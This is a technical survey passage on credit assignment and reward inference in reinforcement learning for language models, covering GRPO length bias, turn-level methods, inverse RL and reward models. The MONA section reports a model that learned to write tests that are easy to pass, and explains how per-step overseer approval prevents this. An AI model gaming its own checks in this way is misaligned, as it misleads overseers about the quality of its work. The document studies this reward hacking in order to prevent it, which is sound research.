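Tan and colleagues found that dividing an action's log-probability by its number of tokens overcorrects for length. The model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". It usually gives "ch" a probability between 0 and 20%, then gives "op" 90 to 99% after "ch". If those probabilities are 10% and 95%, the whole word has a probability of 0.095. Dividing the log-probability by two tokens raises the word's score to about 0.31, although "op" was almost certain after "ch". Dividing by the number of words leaves the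 score at 0.095, because "chop" is one word.

The version that divides by words learned the best policy in each of four kitchen and household tasks. Without correction, the agent learned quickly at first in three of the tasks, but then its performance dropped suddenly. With division by tokens, it learned more slowly in the two kitchen tasks. Wording matters as well as length. "Pick up tomato" is shorter than "pick up the tomato", but the model gives "tomato" an extremely low probability without the article.

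These corrections mainly change where learning starts, as with the robot commands under the first view. TWOSOME's objective has no KL penalty for moving away from the original model, so a command with a low starting probability can still become the most likely if it brings the most reward. With a KL penalty, the objective would also depend on that starting probability.

### Averaging over the tokens of a response

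GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, has no value network. It samples a group of responses to the same question, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same credit, known as its advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The algorithm then averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a response of n tokens gets a weight of A/n. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division by n biases training.

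Suppose that half the responses in a group are correct, so R − mean is +0.5 for a correct response and −0.5 for a wrong one. Leaving out the standard deviation, which is the same for the whole group, the weights are:

| Response | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by a fixed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0005 | +0.0005 |
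| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

In the middle column, training pushes each token of a short wrong answer down ten times as hard as each token of a long one. As a result, wrong answers are more likely to persist if they are long. Training also pushes the tokens of short correct answers up harder than those of long ones.

Dividing by a response's length n changes what is optimized, not just how fast the model learns. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training to increase the expected reward must weight every token by the full R − mean, up to a constant shared by all responses. Dividing by n instead trains the model as if the response had earned (R − mean)/n. This still favors correct answers over wrong ones, but it adds a preference about length that isn't in the reward.

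The bias affects length once part of a response has determined whether the answer will be correct. A model that has made a mistake it can't fix can still reduce the penalty per token by writing more, and a model that has found the answer can get a larger reward per token by stopping. If long and short responses to a question are equally likely to be correct, the positive and negative weights cancel at each length, and dividing by n doesn't favor either long or short responses overall.

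Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, as in the right-hand column. It also omits division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with each version. Responses grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on test problems substantially shorter.

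Responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging rule may explain part of the growth. The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that some of the extra length was useful. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

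*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the role of wrong answers. It found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. But removing the bias doesn't overturn every GRPO result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated a comparison of training on correct and incorrect responses with the unbiased version, and the performance trends stayed the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a tutorial, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate.

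### Turns as actions

For models that work with tools or websites, an engineer can instead treat each complete response, or turn, as one action. In *Turn-PPO*, the value network makes one estimate per turn, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. *Turn-PPO* compares this method with GRPO and ordinary token-level PPO on a simulated web shop and on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target squares. The table gives average rewards, and "crashed" means training failed.

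| Task and model | GRPO | PPO on tokens | PPO on turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Shop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Shop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The turn version did best in every row, but its gains in the shop were small. The discount may explain some of the difference. A discount of 0.99 per action reduces a final reward by about 10% over ten turns, but over a thousand tokens it reduces the reward to 0.00004 of its value, which leaves the early tokens with almost no signal. The token version therefore needed a discount of 1, while the turn version worked well with 0.99. The comparison didn't include a token-level learner that discounts only between turns, as Wen and colleagues propose, so it doesn't separate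 the benefit of larger actions from the benefit of a better discount.

Another problem with turns, which Hu and colleagues address, is that the value of an early choice depends on how well the model handles later ones. Suppose a robot must choose between two roads. The right road is always worth 0.7. The left road has an obstacle, and is worth 1 if the robot gets past it and 0 if it doesn't. The robot currently gets past half the time. If training updates the choice of road first, the left road is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot starts to avoid it and gets less practice with the obstacle. If training first teaches the robot to pass the obstacle every time, the left road is worth 1 and becomes the better choice.

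Their method, SeeUPO, therefore updates the last turn first and works backwards. After each update, it gives more weight to recorded episodes whose later turns have become more likely, rather than collecting new episodes. Hu and colleagues prove that this order leads to the best overall policy in an idealized setting where each turn has its own policy. In practice, a single network handles all the turns, so updating one turn also affects the others.

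Two 14-billion-parameter models were trained on AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated phone apps, and on a benchmark for calling software functions. The table gives the average success rate over both benchmarks, with four attempts per task.

| Training | Unit of action | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2% | 30.2% |
| PPO | Token | 42.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | Token | 40.9% | 42.4% |
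| GSPO | Whole response | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| SeeUPO | Whole turn, last turn first | 53.1% | 60.8% |

GSPO's average was slightly lower than GRPO's for both models, so making the action larger was not enough to improve results. SeeUPO differs in how it passes credit from later turns to earlier ones, and Hu and colleagues report that the reverse order worked better than the other orders they tried.

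### Credit for a turn and credit for its tokens

After a method decides how much credit to give each action, it still has to pass that credit to the action's tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. In its example, one action has six tokens and a credit of 0.6, and another has three tokens and a credit of 1.0. If training adds up the credit over all tokens, the first action contributes 3.6 and the second 3.0, although the second was given more credit. The paper's method, FACTOR, averages within each action first, so the contributions are 0.6 and 1.0.

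To set the credit for an action, FACTOR estimates the chance of success before and after it:

credit = reward + V(state after) − V(state before)

The estimates come from a small value network. To train it, the researchers return to saved points in an episode and let the model continue from each one several times. When the credits for an episode are summed, each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, so the total equals the credit for the whole episode.

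Ma and colleagues tested FACTOR against an earlier method, SERL, on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They ran each method three times with each kind of averaging. The figures are success rates.

| Averaging | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | SERL | 88.5% | 78.6% | 42.3% |
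| Over all tokens | FACTOR | 90.3% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| Within each action first | SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| Within each action first | FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |

Changing only the averaging improved both methods on all three benchmarks, by 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points. Removing the credit for each action lowered FACTOR's success rate by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points. FACTOR needs 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and takes about 25% more time.

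FACTOR averages within each action, which conflicts with the argument from Liu and colleagues. The update follows the expected reward only if every token in an action receives the action's full credit, so a longer action should contribute more terms. Averaging divides each token's weight by the action's length, the same division that Liu and colleagues removed from GRPO, but applied to commands instead of whole responses. If two commands each have a credit of −1, every token in a six-token command is weighted by −1/6, while the only token in a one-token command is weighted by −1.

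Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves an action's average credit but not the direction or size of the update. Their better scores are therefore evidence that averaging within actions helps these agents learn, but not that it represents the reward more faithfully. Averaging may help because a few long commands no longer dominate an update. Engineers who use the method should check whether unsuccessful commands get longer during training.

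### Plans and steps that pay off later

In one of Tan and colleagues' household tasks, an agent has to fetch chips and milk, turn on the television and sit down on the sofa. It receives a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before. When it is carrying both items, it has no free hand for the television, so it must first put one of them on the coffee table. Putting an item down undoes some of its earlier work and brings no immediate reward, so an agent that maximized only immediate reward would have no reason to do it.

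An agent trained on the whole sequence can learn this step because the final reward counts toward everything that led to it. The engineer can either treat the plan as a single action and reward it as a unit, or keep the steps separate and pass the reward back through the value estimates. Both methods favour the same behaviour if they discount future rewards in the same way.

Making a step worthwhile doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. TWOSOME learned the television task, but a PPO agent without a language model failed, even after the researchers removed irrelevant actions from its list. Some of TWOSOME's success may come from knowledge already in the language model. A version trained only to heat a pancake completed the television task in 97% of tests, although the untrained model rarely did.

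Rewarding whole sequences can also teach unwanted setup steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in a test-driven coding task, where a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward when the program passed the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward also reinforced the way the model had written the tests. The model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, which made them less useful for catching errors.

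MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on that step's reward, so passing the tests no longer reinforces writing easy ones. An overseer also scores each step by how useful it seems for the whole task, which keeps the model from ignoring the future altogether. In the coding experiment, this prevented the model from learning to write easy tests.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the overseer scores the tests, and the program then earns 1 if it passes them:

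| Tests | Overseer's score | Chance of passing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 50% | 1.3 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 100% | 1.5 |

Ordinary training without a discount maximizes the total reward, so it favours easy tests. MONA uses the same two rewards but trains the first step only on the overseer's scores, so it favours thorough tests. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the easy tests as a trick, as long as it gives them a lower score.

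MONA loses some of its protection when each action, or step, is made larger, because it removes the incentive to set up a later step but not the incentive to coordinate everything within a step. If the model writes the tests and the program in a single response, and training treats that response as one action, the two rewards are added together and writing easy tests again earns the most reward.

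The source of each step's score also matters. FACTOR gives credit step by step too, but bases it on the predicted final outcome. If easy tests raise the chance of passing from 50% to 100%, FACTOR gives credit for writing them. An overseer whose scores simply predicted the final reward would restore the same incentive, so MONA needs a judgement of each step that doesn't depend on whether the trick works.

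The main drawback of judging each step separately is that the agent can learn a useful setup step only if the overseer recognizes that it is useful. If the overseer in the television task mistakenly scores putting down the chips at 0.3 and holding on to them at 0.5, the agent trained with MONA learns to keep both hands full. With ordinary training, the agent could learn from the final reward that putting them down is better. The overseer also has to score every step, which takes more work than checking the result once, and judging a step gets harder as the gap between the step and its payoff grows.

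## Does a reward inferred from choices depend on how the options are listed?

In inverse reinforcement learning, an engineer infers the reward from people's choices instead of scoring each step. A choice is evidence of a preference only if the person could have done something else, so the engineer needs a list of the alternatives. With the most common method, changing this list changes the inferred reward, even if the new entries are near copies of old ones. Whether the reward still works in a new situation also depends on whether it refers to the person's actions or only to the states those actions lead to.

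### One path on the left, three on the right

The Boltzmann choice model goes back to an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce. It implies that each option o has a desirability v(o), and that people choose it with probability:

P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

The sum runs over all options on the list, so the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Setting v(o) = exp(R(o)), where R is the reward, gives the Boltzmann model. To infer rewards, the observer looks for the values of R that make the observed choices most probable under this model.

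Suppose a person is indifferent between the two sides of an obstacle and passes on the left half the time. An observer who lists one path on each side correctly infers equal rewards. Another observer lists one path on the left and three on the right, which differ only in how wide they swing and all have the reward R_right. The model now gives:

P(left) = exp(R_left) / [exp(R_left) + 3 exp(R_right)]

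This equals 1/2 only if exp(R_left) is three times exp(R_right), so the observer infers that left is worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than right. More data would only make the observer more confident. A robot that adopted this reward would accept a cost of up to 1.10 to pass on the left. (This is the α ln k effect of the entropy bonus in reverse, since the extra names now lower an option's apparent reward.)

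Economists and psychologists call this the duplicates problem, and Gérard Debreu pointed it out in 1960. It also affects language models. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) reversed a learned preference for GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's by listing three GPT-4 answers with one GPT-3.5 answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes giving similar answers less weight.

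The inference is wrong only if people faced with near copies of an option choose differently than the model predicts. If adding two paths on the right did make an indifferent person go left only a quarter of the time, the observer would be right to correct for the length of the list.

### How people choose among similar paths

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and picked a path from start to goal. The 40 people in the control group saw two good paths, one on each side, that were mirror images. The other 37 saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that had the same length and number of turns.

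The control group chose left 47.5% of the time, so the odds of left against right were about 0.9 to 1. The Boltzmann model applies these odds to each right-hand path separately, so it predicts that the group with three right-hand paths will go left 0.9/(0.9 + 3), or 23%, of the time. If people treat the three paths as one option, the rate should stay at 47.5%. The actual rate was 41%. An observer who applied the Boltzmann model to the 37 people in this group would infer that left was worth about 0.72 more than each path on the right, although the control group had slightly preferred the right.

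Bobu and colleagues report that 41% differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. Their test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. If we count the uncertainty in both groups, the 41% result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann model's prediction of 23% and 0.6 from the 47.5% expected if people group similar paths. That favours grouping but doesn't rule out the Boltzmann model. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

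### Giving similar options less weight

The alternative model, LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths. For a path ξ:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all paths, including ξ itself. The similarity s depends on features of the paths, such as their length or their distance from an obstacle. It is highest for paths with identical features (set to 1 here) and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the features move apart. For an indifferent person with one path on the left and three on the right, the model predicts:

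| Similarity between the right-hand paths | Weight of each right-hand path | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Boltzmann model) | 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 40% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 50% |

Bobu and colleagues assumed a similarity of 1 for their prediction, and the 41% they observed falls between the last two rows.

The observer still has to decide what makes two paths similar. Bobu and colleagues set the width of the bell curve automatically from a sample of paths, which corrects for a change of units that affects all features equally. But if the observer converts only the obstacle distance from metres to centimetres, that feature dominates the comparison, and paths that used to count as copies become separate options. With LESS, the result therefore depends less on the list of paths but more on how the observer encodes their features.

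In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated demonstrations from either LESS or the Boltzmann model, then inferred the reward with each model. They tested eight rewards, with 150 random sets of demonstrations for each. The true reward got a higher probability when they used the same model for both steps, whichever model it was. LESS is therefore the better choice only if people behave more as LESS predicts, and the main evidence for that is the online study. LESS also did better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated person judged similarity partly by features that the observer didn't know about.

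The simulations also show how the error arises when there are many paths. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many similar alternatives, because they would have been about as good. It learns too much from a path that has few similar alternatives.

A real robot arm has too many possible movements to list, so engineers compare a demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues tested how much the inferred reward depends on the sample. Twelve people guided an arm holding a coffee mug by hand, keeping it close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. For each demonstration, the researchers inferred the reward with ten different samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 movements. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of up to 100 movements, but the two methods did not differ with 300 or more.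 The table task showed a similar trend. In the body task, the methods differed only with the largest samples.

When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the result reversed: with small samples of alternatives, the Boltzmann model was now more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations with unusual features dominated its inferences regardless of which alternatives were sampled. Because nobody knew the participants' true rewards, the test can't show which model inferred them more accurately.

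### Options the person never had

A list can also contain options that weren't available to the person, or leave out options that were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

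Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from such mistakes in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available, and the robot used the Boltzmann model to infer a reward from it, but with the wrong list of alternatives. The loss in the table is the true reward the robot would have earned using the correct list, minus what it earned using the wrong one. A negative loss means the mistake helped. Each row is an average over 24 cases.

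| Was the best path available to the person? | Mistake in the robot's list | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds unavailable options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds unavailable options | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the largest being 24.7.

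An example shows why the combination in the last row does so much harm. Suppose a commuter dislikes long journeys, but roadworks leave only routes of 8 and 10 minutes, so the commuter takes the 8-minute route. An observer who doesn't know about the roadworks lists routes of 4, 6 and 8 minutes. The commuter seems to have picked the longest one, so an observer using the Boltzmann model infers the strongest liking for long journeys that they consider possible. If the observer also lists the 10-minute route, the chosen route is no longer the longest, and the best fit is a reward of about 0.21 per extra minute. This still has the wrong sign but is much weaker.

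Exchanging the robot's list with the person's real options turns the mistake in the first row into the mistake in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is 0 if the person would choose the same path from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. They also tested a bias that real people might have, using a simulated person who considered only paths that ended at the square marked "goal", although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the other paths, and its loss was 0.666.

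They advise listing too many options rather than too few, since leaving out real options is part of the worst mistake. But a longer list can worsen the duplicates problem if the extra entries are mostly near copies on one side. An observer can reduce both risks by including a wide range of options and giving similar ones less weight, though neither study tested this combination.

### Rewards that mention actions

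Even with a perfect list of options, the observer has to decide what the reward may depend on. Someone who presses the left button at a junction may want to be on the left or may just like that button. A reward r(s) depends only on the state, while a reward r(s, a) can also favour an action for its own sake.

*Reward shaping* makes these explanations hard to separate. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state and change the reward to:

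r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same because, in the sum of discounted rewards, the Φ added on entering each state cancels the Φ subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell r from r̂.

This ambiguity is harmless until the observer writes the shaped reward as a function of state and action. Suppose action a always leads from s to the state T(s, a). The shaped reward is then:

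r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The old destination T(s, a) is now built into the reward for action a. If the same action later leads somewhere else, the agent still receives the reward for going to the old destination.

The method that Fu and colleagues study, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), produces a reward of this kind unless the engineer restricts it. AIRL trains a policy π to imitate the demonstrations and a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as:

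D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Here f is the inferred reward. Once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so D is 1/2 everywhere. Then exp(f) equals π, so f equals ln π. If the demonstrator maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus with weight 1, then ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the action's *advantage*. The advantage depends on where each action leads, so it depends on the dynamics (the transition probabilities) during training.

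Suppose button 0 takes a robot left to a charger worth 1, button 1 takes it right to a blank wall worth 0, and the episode then ends. With the entropy bonus, V is ln(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31. Subtracting V from each button's value gives an inferred reward of −0.31 for button 0 and −1.31 for button 1. A demonstrator with this reward goes to the charger 73% of the time. If an engineer then swaps the wires so that button 0 leads to the wall, a new robot trained on the inferred reward still prefers button 0 and goes to the wall 73% of the time. If the observer had inferred a reward of 1 for being at the charger, the new robot would learn to press button 1.

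Swapping what two action names do changes the dynamics. The proof that renaming is harmless doesn't cover this case, because the transitions are swapped while the inferred rewards stay with the old names. An engineer who knows about the swap can correct for it by swapping the two rewards as well. A reward that depends only on the state needs no correction.

### When a state-only reward transfers

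Fu and colleagues consider tasks whose true reward depends only on the state. They prove that if the dynamics meet a condition called decomposability, and the observer infers a state-only reward that reproduces the best policy, then the inferred reward equals the true one plus a constant. The inferred reward therefore gives the right policy under any other dynamics too.

To see why, let the inferred reward be r(s) + φ(s). Both rewards lead to the same policy, so their Q-values can differ only by some function of the state, f(s). The Bellman equation then requires, for every action available in s:

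φ(s) = γ E[f(s′)] − f(s)

Neither φ(s) nor f(s) depends on the action, so E[f(s′)] can't either. If each action's outcome is deterministic, all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same f. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step. Decomposability means that all states are linked, directly or through others, so f and φ are both constant.

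A robot on a chequerboard shows what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no square leads to both colours. If rewards aren't discounted, an observer could add 5 to the reward for every white square and subtract 5 for every black one without changing the robot's best route to a goal. But if the robot later becomes able to stand still, it could earn an extra 5 at every step by staying on a white square.

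The second theorem states the converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is easy to show for rewards that depend on the action. If the inferred reward favours button 0 over button 1 in some state, then in a world where both buttons lead to the same place, the agent is indifferent under the true reward but not under the inferred one. The theorem is too strong for rewards that also depend on the next state, because the shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the best policy under any dynamics. This reward depends on the state the agent reaches, so it changes with the dynamics.

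In small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, AIRL recovered the true reward when Fu and colleagues let the learned reward depend only on states. When they let it depend on actions too, AIRL recovered an advantage function instead. After they changed the transitions, the state-only reward still led to the best policy, while the state-action reward led to one only slightly better than random.

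They also tested AIRL in a maze where the demonstrator had to go left around a wall, then moved the wall for the test so that the only way was to the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led to the goal. Methods with state-action rewards encouraged the old, blocked route. In another test, they shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated ant. A policy trained on the inferred state-only reward learned to turn the ant around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and one copied from the intact ant scored −58.8.

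Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. An older method that evaluates whole trajectories scored about −43 on the disabled ant with a state-only reward and about −45 without the restriction. It also did badly on most of the original tasks, so it had probably not learned a useful reward.

### What a state-only reward misses

Some preferences concern acts and not only their results. A passenger may dislike sharp braking even if the car stops in the same place, and a person may refuse to lie even when the lie would change nothing. A state-only reward can't express such preferences. An engineer can add the agent's last action to the state, but then the reward depends on action names, and swapping the wires causes the same trouble as before.

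Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The standard reward for this task penalizes large motor commands, which may explain part of the gap, but Fu and colleagues didn't test this. The difference was much smaller on three other tasks.

The decomposability theorem can also fail when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose every button sends the robot to a random square. All squares are linked, so the theorem's condition holds, but we can't infer which squares the robot likes from the button it chooses. The proof fails because E[f(s′)] can be the same for every action even if f differs between squares.

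*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the condition with another example, in which one of three states can lead to any of the three and the other two are traps. It proposes a different condition, that under the demonstrator's policy only constant functions of the state keep the same expected value from one step to the next. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) shows that large random worlds almost always satisfy this condition, and concludes that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm. But the new condition averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it can also hold for the robot whose buttons all do the same thing.

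Their experiments are more convincing than this argument. They used PPO to infer state-only rewards and soft actor-critic to train new policies on them. In five transfers to altered mazes or altered ants, the new policies did almost as well as ones trained on the true reward. Transfer was poor when they also used soft actor-critic to infer the rewards. So two observers can see the same demonstrations, impose the same restriction, and still infer rewards of very different quality.

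Without any restriction on the reward, an inferred reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that transfer cannot be guaranteed for arbitrary transition probabilities or discount factors, although changing the starting state does no harm. Suppose one reward gives 1 when an action leaves the agent in place and 0.5 when it moves the agent, and another gives the reverse. If both outcomes are equally likely, the action's expected reward is 0.75 under either. If the agent later stays put nine times in ten, the expected reward is 0.95 under the first and 0.55 under the second. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for many standard models of choice, the inferred reward can be badly wrong after even a small change in the dynamics.

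### Watching the same person with different controls

An observer can learn more by watching the same person under different dynamics, and swapped controls are a simple case. Let b be how much more the person likes pressing button 0 than button 1, and let c be how much more they like being on the left than on the right. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds of pressing button 0 is:

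- b + c, if button 0 leads left;
- b − c, if button 0 leads right.

Suppose the person presses button 0 nine times out of ten under the original wiring, so b + c is ln 9, or about 2.2. They could like the button, the left side or both. If they press it only one time in ten after getting used to the swapped wiring, b − c is about −2.2, so b is 0 and they care only about the side. If they press it half the time, b − c is 0, so b and c are both about 1.1 and they like the button and the side equally. By seeing choices under both wirings, the observer can infer a reward that depends on actions without confusing an action with its usual result.

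*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that demonstrations from at least two experts with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics can yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics. Earlier work required a weaker condition on how the dynamics differ, but it assumed that the observer knew the experts' exact policies. That condition is not enough when the observer has only a limited number of demonstrations.

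In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose which dynamics to watch next. Their method picks the ones that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. They prove that part of the remaining error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that don't affect behaviour under any available dynamics, so more demonstrations can't remove it.

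The test used random worlds with 20 states and five actions, where rewards could depend on both the state and the action. The observer saw 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows the largest loss of reward on any of them, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly varied" sets, all ten training dynamics differed strongly from one another, while in the "unevenly varied" sets, some were much more alike than others.

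| What the observer did | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward, choosing the dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred a reward, taking the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred a reward from one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied the behaviour from one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Inferring a reward worked worse than copying the demonstrator when there was only one set of dynamics. Letting the observer choose the dynamics helped most when they varied unevenly, because an observer who takes them in turn sees many demonstrations under nearly identical dynamics.

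In a further test with 100 mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by the method achieved as much as 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In some of these, the demonstrator could still move around and did so at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

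## Does it matter whether a reward model scores tokens or whole responses?

Developers of language models usually infer rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give that response the higher score. An *explicit* reward model has an extra layer that turns the network's internal summary of the whole response into a score. An *implicit* reward model instead calculates the score from the probabilities that the language model gives to the response's tokens. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. Only the reward calculation differed, so the study is close to a controlled test of how that calculation affects what a reward model learns.

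### Two formulas for the same preferences

A language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers called the hidden representation, h(x, y). The explicit reward multiplies this list by a list of trained weights u and adds up the results:

r_EX(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The implicit reward is:

r_IM(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a positive constant. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this reward is a sum with one term per token. If training doubles the probability of the response "go left", the reward for that response is β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

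Both kinds of model learn by minimizing the same loss on each comparison:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The σ term is the Boltzmann model's probability of picking y⁺ over y⁻. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher.

The implicit formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives:

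r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy's implicit reward recovers any explicit reward that produced the policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The two forms can therefore express the same preferences, but they can generalize differently from a limited set of comparisons.

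### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues first analyse a simplified case in which only the last layer learns and the hidden representations stay fixed. Leaving out the prompts, one training step on a comparison changes the explicit reward of another response z by:

Δr_EX(z) = η g h(z) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]

η is the learning rate, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The formula contains the representation of z but not its tokens. If the network represents two sentences alike, training on one also raises the reward of the other.

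Suppose the chosen response is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", and the model never trains on "Sure" or "Never". For simplicity, let each response's representation be a single number: 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Sure", −0.9 for "Never" and −1 for "No". The step raises the reward of "Sure" by 1.8ηg and lowers that of "Never" by the same amount, so the explicit model ranks the new pair correctly.

In the implicit model, each token has its own weights in the output layer. These weights give the token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Training on "Yes" over "No" changes only the scores of those two tokens. Suppose it raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1:

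| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Change in implicit reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.76 | +0.64 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.36 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |

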